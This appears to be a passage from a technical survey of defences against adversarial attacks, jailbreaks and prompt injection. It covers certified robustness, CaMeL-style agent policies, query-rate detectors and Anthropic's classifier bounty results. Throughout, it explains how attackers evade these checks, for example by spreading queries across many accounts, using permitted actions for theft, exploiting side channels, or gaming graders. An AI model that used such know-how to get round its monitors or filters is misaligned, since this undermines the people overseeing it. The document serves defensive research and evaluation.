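The narrow range at 8/255 comes with a 20-point loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Melis and colleagues list a best certified accuracy of 40.39% for this setting, from SortNet, a specialized network that labels 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison is far more accurate, both under AutoAttack and on unaltered images, but has no certificate.

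SortNet's design limits how fast its output can change. If the output changes by at most K (a Lipschitz constant) for each unit the input moves, and it exceeds the decision threshold by z, then no input change smaller than z/K can alter the label. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too high. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, even if together they never stretch any distance that much. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes such estimates as overly pessimistic and the resulting certified distances as correspondingly small.

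Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the problem by using layers that never increase distances, so K stays at 1 however many layers there are. Their networks have 1 to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million, and they achieve higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. But to control K, they replaced attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words, with simple shifts of neighbouring values, so their method does not directly provide a certificate for language models.

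### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which doesn't analyse the network, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The noise in each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives label A to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote stays at A for every image within the radius

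R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(s) is the probability that a normal variable lies less than s standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p is 0.9 and 1.16 when p is 0.99.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

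1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive label A.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p by a method that gives too high a limit at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, decline to certify the image.

If all 100,000 copies receive label A, the lower limit p satisfies p^100,000 = 0.001, so p = 0.99993. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81 and, with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.9, the largest radius any image can get with these settings. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum only to about 2.2.

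### Why these samples cover every input in the ball

A thousand failed jailbreaks put an upper limit on the average success rate of attacks from one source, but not on the success rate of any particular rare attack. The 100,000 noisy copies also measure only an average, but the smoothed system uses that average to make its decision, and a small change to the image cannot shift it far.

The noisy copies of an image x and of a nearby image x + δ come from two overlapping clouds. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that has the given p at x but the fewest votes for A at x + δ. This turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that all the copies with other labels lie as far as possible in the direction of the change. Its share of votes for A at x + δ is

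Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the size of the change. With p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and a change of size 0.5, this is Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%. It reaches 50% at a distance of 1.16, which is the certified radius. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes, and because the noise is the same in every direction, the limit holds for all changes of that size.

The original classifier may still contain a hidden set like the one defined by h(x). But if only one noisy copy in a billion falls in that set, those copies can change the vote by only one part in a billion. Smoothing therefore removes the effect of isolated hidden points without anyone having to find them. The certificate covers only the voting system, so it doesn't apply if a developer ships the original classifier without the vote.

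The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the estimate of p too high. It doesn't mean that 0.1% of the images within the radius are vulnerable. If the estimate is correct, none of them are. On average, at most one in 1,000 tested images would receive a radius that is too large.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a classifier that was 44% accurate. Later versions use a generative model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the cleaned copies can differ substantially from the original images. They report higher certified accuracy on three datasets, including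 ImageNet, after training the classifier on especially misleading examples of this error.

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. In a picture of 268,203 values, even a radius of 1.9 allows a change of less than 1/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255, as in the usual tests of adversarial training, moves such a picture a distance of about 16. A certificate that uses one measure of change may therefore give a developer little information about attacks that use another.

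Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card, so they certified only 500 test pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250. An ordinary prediction takes 0.15 seconds when the system votes over 100 noisy copies of the picture, but with so few votes it declined to answer for 12% of pictures. An attacker can make it decline far more often by pushing a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate still holds in these cases because it doesn't guarantee that the system will answer.

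### Certificates that count edits to text

Text certificates usually cover only attacks that add or change a limited number of tokens. Erase-and-check, for example, protects a filter against tokens added to the end of a harmful request. The system runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to 20, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter flags a request on its own, the system must also block that request with up to 20 tokens added to the end, because one of the versions it checks is the original request.

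This takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the system has to try every combination of deletions, which comes to 20,876 versions for a 50-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless versions, independently, even 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts.

Voting can also provide a certificate for text. RobustRAG, a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, divides the documents into groups, gets an answer from each, and combines the answers to limit the influence of any one group. Suppose an agent answers a question once from each of ten documents, and eight documents give one answer while two give another. An attacker who rewrites two documents can only reduce the majority to six against four, so the answer stays the same. Rewriting three could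 produce a tie. The certificate holds for any wording in the rewritten documents, but only up to a fixed number of them. It also protects a false answer just as well if most of the documents are wrong.

A paraphrase can fall outside a certificate that counts edits, because it can change every word and keep the meaning. "How do I get wine out of my carpet?" and "What removes merlot stains from a rug?" ask for nearly the same thing but share no words. A certificate for three changed words, or for 20 added ones, doesn't cover the change from one to the other. Erase-and-check guarantees only that added tokens won't hide a request the filter already recognizes, so it guarantees nothing about a paraphrase the filter misses. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested missed far more rewritten requests than unchanged ones with extra sentences around them.

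A pixel change of 2/255 rarely alters the right answer, but inserting "not" into an instruction can reverse it. A system proven never to change its output after a one-word edit must therefore be wrong for some inputs. A better condition would require the same output only for prompts that ask for the same thing, but no program can list those prompts or reliably recognize them.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

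Agents allow a different kind of proof because their most serious failures are actions. Software outside the model can check an action before it happens, even if nobody can predict what the model will write. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which takes this approach. Nasr and colleagues left this class of designs out of their tests.

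Suppose a user tells an agent to email the March invoice to the address in a supplier's latest message. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the message, extract the address, send the invoice.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted message and returns an address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
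4. Before the email goes out, fixed rules check these labels and either allow the action, block it or ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the message cannot add a bank transfer to the plan, because the plan was complete before any model read the message. But the message can still contain the attacker's address, which the model would return. Whether the invoice goes there depends on the rules. A rule that allows invoices to go to any address found in an email would permit the theft, and a rule that always requires the user's approval would prevent it only if the user notices that the address is wrong.

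*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's published results. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL's developers also showed two ways to leak information without breaking its rules. These leaks, called side channels, pass information through a program's behaviour. If a plan fetches a web page only when a private file contains a certain name, the page's owner learns whether the name is there. The labels follow the data a program passes along, but they do not always cover what an outsider can infer from the steps the program takes.

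### Proving that untrusted text cannot authorize an action

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, a preprint from July 2026, Shkolnikov (2026) proves a property called non-interference. Here it means that nothing in an untrusted source can change the agent's assigned task or authorize an action. The system gives every input one of four trust levels, according to where it came from. From highest to lowest, these are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and material from the web or from tools. A small program called a monitor then applies fixed rules:

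- A value made from several inputs gets the lowest of their trust levels.
- The task comes from the input with the highest level.
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a set level.

The monitor doesn't read the text, so it treats a harmless web page and a malicious one identically. Its decisions depend only on combinations of labels, which are few enough to check exhaustively. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations and found no violation. Longer chains of inputs add no new risk, because combining a value with another input can lower its trust level but never raise it. Checking every case is therefore a valid proof here, though it would be infeasible for prompts.

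The proof does not assume that the language model is trustworthy. Even a model with an undetectable backdoor could not authorize an action, because the monitor decides without considering what the model writes. But Shkolnikov does assume that the operator is honest, each input is labeled correctly, and attackers have not tampered with the monitor or the program that carries out actions.

A separate part of the system is meant to keep injected instructions out of the agent's written answers. The model first rewrites untrusted text as plain statements without commands, then answers from labelled blocks of the rewritten text. Shkolnikov offers no proof for this part. In a test with fixed attacks, the system resisted 94% of injections, compared with 27% for the bare model. One successful injection made the system answer with a haiku when asked to summarize the relationship between two characters.

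Shkolnikov then ran adaptive attacks, using a larger language model than the one under attack. Some attackers knew the design and had a copy of the rewriting step, while others worked only from the system's replies. They had ten tries in each of 30 scenarios. None of 12 attempts to trigger an action succeeded. Twelve independent failures alone would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, so confidence in this result comes from the proof. The test mainly checks that the software behaves as described.

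The defence of the written answers held in 87% of scenarios against the more successful attackers, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%. The interval includes the 94% from the fixed test, so these results cannot show whether adapting helped the attackers. They also come from one developer testing his own system on one model.

### Testing the rules with an adaptive attacker

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested systems like CaMeL on fixed attacks. Such tests also made twelve defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and tries several approaches. The attacker can optimize the injected text, disguise where it came from, persuade the user to approve an action, or look for side channels. Testers should report how often attacks succeed, how many tasks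 the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much computation the defence adds.

They first ran this protocol on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls. The check itself is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works. Their adaptive attack aimed at this model by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already approved. The attack was defence-aware but used one fixed template, so it didn't learn from the agent's replies. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the figures are averages of three runs:

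| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which is a sign that the adaptive attack was weak. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack wherever it works better, and taking the higher success rate for each application gives a mean of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction look harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. They describe the result as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Their organization develops security tools based on the same approach.

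The banking tasks provide the best evidence that Progent's rules helped. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 31.9% of these tasks both with and without Progent, while attack success fell from 19.0% to 1.9%. On Slack, task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, so some of the protection may have come from the agent doing less. The workspace tasks can't show any reduction in successful attacks because none succeeded even without a defence. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

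Progent's developers had found success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. The two sets of results agree, but neither shows what a strong search would achieve. Narisetty and colleagues name the next attack to try, in which an attacker might reach his goal using only permitted calls. If it worked, it would show that the list of permissions was bad, but not that the checking program's logic was flawed.

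### From authorized actions to harm

Every proof replaces "no harm" with a condition that a program can check. For an agent, the condition is usually that each action follows a policy. Someone still has to write a policy that forbids harmful actions and allows useful ones, and the proof doesn't help with that. If the policy lets an agent pay invoices of up to $500, an attacker can use a forged invoice to steal $499 without the agent violating the policy.

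The policy is hard to write for many useful tasks. For example, a user may want the agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar, which requires letting untrusted text influence an action. Blocking that influence makes the agent useless for the task, but allowing it gives an attacker some control. The policy could instead require the user to approve each case, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

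Labels can be wrong too. Most of these systems trust all user input, but a user may paste in a paragraph from a malicious page. FIDES, another system that tracks the origin of data, treats a value as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. In both cases the monitor follows its rules and still allows an attack.

None of these rules checks whether the agent's answer is true. A poisoned document can make the agent write a misleading summary, and someone who believes it may then make the payment that the rules kept the agent from making. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals. A proof about the design also does not rule out errors in the software that implements it.

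Narisetty and colleagues compare these defences to the standard remedy for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website becomes a command to its database. Programmers stopped it by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. This keeps the text from becoming a command, but a user can still type a false name. Similarly, a rule that an agent may pay only accounts on an approved list doesn't prevent most kinds of harm, but it rules out one serious kind, payment to an unapproved account, even if the attacker controls every word the model writes.

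| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof for message tags | Attackers within the stated limits almost never forge a tag | The underlying problem is hard; the key stays secret | Stolen keys; false messages from an honest sender |
| Interval bounds and Lipschitz limits | No change within the stated distance alters the label | The verifier and the bounds are correct | Larger or different changes; images that the method cannot certify |
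| Randomized smoothing | The vote keeps the same label within the radius, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per certificate | The noise is random; the deployed system uses the vote | Larger changes; attacks that make the system decline to answer |
| Erase-and-check | The filter blocks a request it recognizes even after a limited number of added tokens | The filter recognizes the plain request | Paraphrases; longer additions |
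| Voting over documents | A limited number of rewritten documents cannot change the answer | The attacker controls no more documents than the limit | Errors shared by most of the documents |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan, and each action obeys the policy | The labels, the policy and the program that runs the plan are correct | False values in permitted actions; misleading text; side channels |
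| Shkolnikov's monitor | Untrusted text cannot change the task or authorize an action | The operator is honest; the labels, monitor and action software are sound | Injections that affect only the answer; false information |
| Progent's permission check | A tool call runs only if the list permits it | The list is correct, although a language model writes and extends it | Harmful use of permitted calls; a model tricked into extending the list |

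## Limiting and monitoring an attacker's queries

A developer who cannot prove that a model resists every attacker can still limit how many tries an attacker gets, provided the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer then claims that attackers who send fewer than q queries rarely succeed and that the service keeps every attacker below q, but either part of this claim can be false. A limit of 100 queries would have cut the success rate of the automated search against MELON on GPT-5 Mini by about half or more. But if the limit applies to each account, an attacker with eight accounts can still make all 800 of the search's queries.

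### Rate limits and coarser replies

A rate limit caps the number of queries per minute or per day. In 2019, Google's image-labelling service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran the Boundary Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and needed an average of 14,720 queries to get a chosen wrong label. At Google's limit, that would take about eight minutes. At 100 queries a day, it would take 148 days, but an attacker who split the queries across 148 accounts could still finish in one day.

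Such a low limit would also drive away honest customers who need to label thousands of photographs. The limit has to be higher than the number of queries the heaviest honest users make and lower than the number the most efficient attack needs, and there may be no such limit. It is also easy to overestimate how many queries an attack needs. A developer who had tried only random search on the spam filter of Suya and colleagues might have thought a limit of 100 queries safe, but their adaptive search needed far fewer.

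When a model returns less detailed replies, such as labels without scores, attackers need more queries. This makes it easier to set a query limit that interrupts attacks but that honest users never reach.

### A detector that looks for similar queries

A rate limit treats all queries alike, although an attacker's queries usually look unusual: he sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The detector that Chen and colleagues built looks for this pattern in four steps:

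1. A small neural network turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. The detector saves these numbers separately for each account, either for a fixed time or up to a fixed number of queries.
3. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 saved images closest to it and averages the 50 distances.
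4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises a flag and clears the account's history. The service then bans the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query gave him away.

Suppose the detector used three neighbours instead of 50 and a threshold of 1. A holiday photograph at distances of 4, 5 and 6 from its nearest neighbours has an average distance of 5, so it passes. An attacker's latest picture, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from his earlier ones, has an average distance of 0.2, so it triggers a flag. Chen and colleagues set the real threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger a flag if someone sent them all in random order.

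The Boundary Attack always succeeded eventually, but it triggered 288 flags on average, so the attacker would have needed about that many accounts. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 flags. Both attacks triggered one flag for every 51 queries. This is the highest rate the detector can produce, because it needs 50 saved images for a comparison and starts again after each flag. An attacker can therefore make 50 queries from each new account without being flagged. Square Attack would often finish within 50 queries, but it needs scores, and Chen and colleagues designed their detector for services that return only labels.

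They also attacked their own detector with queries altered to look less alike. The most successful version of this attack triggered 97 flags. An attacker with one account could avoid every flag by waiting for his old queries to expire, but this would take over a year if the service kept queries for 100 hours. With 97 accounts, he would not have to wait.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector designed for attackers who have many accounts. The detector keeps one database for the whole service, so a new account gives the attacker no advantage. It computes 50 short codes from strips of pixels in each image and flags the image if more than 25 match those of any earlier image. The service rejects a flagged query but doesn't ban the account, so an innocent user who triggers a false alarm loses only one answer.

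Blacklight flagged HopSkipJump after six or seven queries on average, and none of the five attacks tested succeeded within 100,000 queries. When Li and colleagues had the 2019 detector reject flagged queries as Blacklight does, the attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, because it flagged fewer than 2% of their queries. That detector needs effective bans to stop an attack. Blacklight's protection depends on its memory of earlier queries, which the service has to clear periodically to save space. If the service cleared it daily, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed the next day would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

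### False alarms on ordinary traffic

If each query independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. A service that banned accounts at the first flag would lose many of its heaviest users. If it waited for 50 flags, the same customer could send about 50,000 images before a ban, but an attacker would also get about 2,550 queries from each account instead of 51.

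Unrelated images are also an easy test for false alarms, since many honest users send similar images, such as stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes these false alarms to detectors that compare queries one pair at a time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a detector that examines whole sequences instead. It first collects similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's scores for them are related over time. The scores should be related in an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies.

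The table shows how many sequences of 50 queries each detector flagged, out of 100 of each kind:

| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, retuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Camera stills, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks on ImageNet | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Camera stills, ImageNet | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated ImageNet photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |

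Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but it then missed about half the attacks. The new detector avoided this trade-off on these sequences, though it may not on others. A camera filming an approaching car, for example, could also produce scores that rise steadily from frame to frame.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who knew its design. But in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues adapted attacks to four such detectors, including Blacklight, and raised the success rate to almost 100%. Blacklight still catches attacks that aren't adapted to it. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), it flagged competing attacks in 95% to 100% of runs.

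The new detector's developers ran two versions of the 2023 attack against its first step, the search for similar queries. Neither succeeded on any of 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. The developers acknowledge that this does not rule out a successful attack. The test also looks weak, because the same two versions succeeded against default Blacklight 0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and only 35% and 55% on ImageNet, far below the rates Feng and colleagues achieved with their best versions. As of mid-2026, the newest detector has withstood an attack designed for its predecessors, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a tailored attack.

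### The price of accounts

Suppose an attack triggers 500,000 flags before it succeeds, and the service bans an account after 50. The attacker needs 500,000 ÷ 50 = 10,000 accounts. If the service acts on only some of the flags, he needs fewer:

accounts needed = flags triggered × share of flags acted on ÷ flags that lead to a ban.

The prices in the table are invented. The higher one might apply if each account needs its own phone number and payment card.

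| How the service responds | Accounts needed | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts every flag at once | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Staff review one flag in ten | 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| It bans accounts once a day, after each has triggered 10,000 flags | 50 | $500 | $5 |
| Nobody acts on the flags | 1 | $10 | $0.10 |

The detector works equally well in every row, but the price of an account and the service's response to a flag vary. Together, these two factors can reduce the attacker's cost from $100,000 to ten cents. Feng and colleagues consider extra accounts so cheap that they call the 2019 detector trivially breakable.

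Well-funded organizations can obtain accounts in these numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts exchanged over 16 million messages with the model, an average of roughly 670 each. A jailbreak search could spread its queries across accounts in the same way.

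### Comparing conversations across accounts

Matching pixels doesn't help with text, because an attacker can reword a request completely. An attacker can also split a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that groups requests by meaning, whichever account they come from. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set level, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse. Five requests that score 0.4 each would pass a monitor that alarms at 0.8, but together they could trigger this review.

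In simulated traffic, the monitor caught split-up cyberattacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor did, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. During a two-month exercise in which testers tried to defeat it, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt in different accounts. However, its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one in their main tests, and a popular service may have far more.

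### Attacks that a query limit does not reach

Chen and colleagues say that their detector cannot catch attacks prepared on another model, and suggest combining it with adversarial training on images built against several other models. In their test, this training cut the success rates of two kinds of such attacks from 59% to 16% and from 74% to 14%, but raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

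Similarity detectors also do not stop an attacker who will accept any mistake. The classifier that Chen and colleagues protected was 92% accurate, so one who sent it pictures unrelated to each other would find an error after about 13 on average.

Once one person has found a working attack, others can use it without searching. If a jailbreak costs $100,000 to find and 10,000 people use it, the search costs $10 per person, and each may need only one query. A monitor that compares accounts may detect the same prompt coming from many people, but perhaps only after some of them have their answers.

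An attacker can query an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, as many times as he likes on his own computer, and nobody can count the queries or ban him. The same is true of a hosted model if someone steals its parameters or makes a close enough copy.

A prompt injection may succeed the first time an agent reads the planted text. The agent uses the victim's account, so limiting that account's queries does not restrict the attacker, and banning it would punish the victim.

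### Evidence for a claimed limit

To show that attackers with fewer than q queries rarely succeed, testers should switch off the limits and bans, run their strongest attacks, including some that target the defence's design, and record the share of targets broken after each number of queries. The developer must then set the limit below the fewest queries that any successful attack needed, rather than below the average, which a few hard targets can inflate, as they did for Square Attack. Later attacks may need even fewer queries, so the developer must also leave a margin and repeat the test as attacks improve.

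A different test is needed to show that the service keeps attackers below q queries. The developer turns the query limits and monitoring back on, gives the testers a budget in money instead of queries, and lets them buy accounts. The staff who review flags should have their normal workload and not know when the test is running. The developer should also report how many flags arrive each day, what share of them staff review, how long it takes to ban an account, and how often honest users get banned. If testers with $10,000 get 200,000 queries through before the service stops them, then q is at least 200,000 for an attacker with that budget, even if the official limit is 100 per account.

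## Judging a deployed safeguard from its test record

Since January 2025, Anthropic has published several rounds of tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models against jailbreaks about weapons. Hundreds of people have attacked the filters for a possible reward, and outside experts have attacked them with automated tools. The record includes long periods without a successful attack, a few serious failures and several design changes, so readers can check how far the tests support each published claim.

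The filters are language models that Anthropic trains on artificial examples. Another model writes these examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the original design, an input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off at any point.

### What the filters have to prevent

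The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, which begins with the developer stating what the safeguard has to achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) says Anthropic's filters should stop people without scientific training from using a model to carry out complex work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people can't check the answers themselves, so they need reliable and detailed help with nearly every step. The filters therefore have to stop universal jailbreaks, which the paper defines as methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain.

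By this standard, an attacker who gets three dangerous answers out of ten has not broken the safeguard. Willison (2025) objected on his blog that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He is right about attackers who already know most of a process and are stuck on one step, but the universal standard fits better for a novice who needs help throughout. Sharma and colleagues describe, only as an illustration, a process of many steps in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers in detail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and someone with a partial answer may find the rest in a textbook.

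### A prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic

For the first human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part over two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all of them. Another language model scored each answer against a list of key facts, and an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of one from a model with no safeguards. Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants and usually let them resubmit once after telling them which answers had passed. The attackers were therefore query-adaptive and, to some extent, defence-aware.

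Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant's reports together answered more than six.

These partial successes are hard to interpret because participants produced many of the best reports by exploiting the scoring. Some reworded questions until they sounded harmless, and others got very long replies that happened to mention enough of the listed facts. This makes the filters look weaker than they were. But participants could earn their money with answers that contained only half the detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

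Anthropic did not count one report that seemed to answer everything, because it traced the result to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a claim about the whole service would have to count it, since an attacker benefits whichever part fails.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract's figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that interval. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each, so the total is weak evidence of what one person could do in 200 hours.

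The result also applies to a prototype that nobody would ship, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built versions that refused far less, but they tested these only on prepared attacks. One version, for chemical weapons, cut the success rate of such attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Another covered the same subjects as the prototype and refused about 1.74% of traffic. It did better than the prototype on a sample of the participants' old prompts, but Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody had designed those prompts to beat it. The January evidence therefore covers human attackers only for the strict prototype. For the usable versions it covers only fixed attacks, so it doesn't show that people tried and failed to break one.

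### A public challenge that lasted just long enough

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week, and it reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons, which participants had to pass in order. The company counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

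Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which required feeding in parts of the answer and making changes for some questions. The other two got every question answered, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

A five-day test would have ended with no successes. The successes may have come late because participants were learning, or because Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day. Statements about the challenge also went out of date quickly. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all the levels but that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, the company announced that someone had found one.

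One universal jailbreak disproves any claim that this version had none, but it is a poor basis for estimating how hard they are to find. If discoveries came at a constant average rate, one in 3,700 hours would be compatible with a rate between one in about 660 hours and one in about 146,000 (a 95% interval calculated from the count, not a figure from Anthropic). The result also doesn't show that the challenge version was weaker than the January prototype. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would have had a 28% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in the prototype's 4,720 hours of testing.

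Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are fair, but the company can fix a weakness only if someone notices the attack, and the challenge didn't test whether anyone would.

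### Four designs and their failure rates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. Further tests of the old design had exposed a common weakness. One filter saw only the request and the other saw only the reply, so attackers could make each look harmless by itself. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the damage varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

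They developed three new designs. The exchange classifier checks each reply together with the request that led to it. The two-stage version saves money by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and passing about 10% of it to a larger one. The production version first screens traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores.

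Participants in a bounty programme attacked each design, again with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Design | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate |
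|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If a test produces μ such events on average, the chance of exactly k is

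e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

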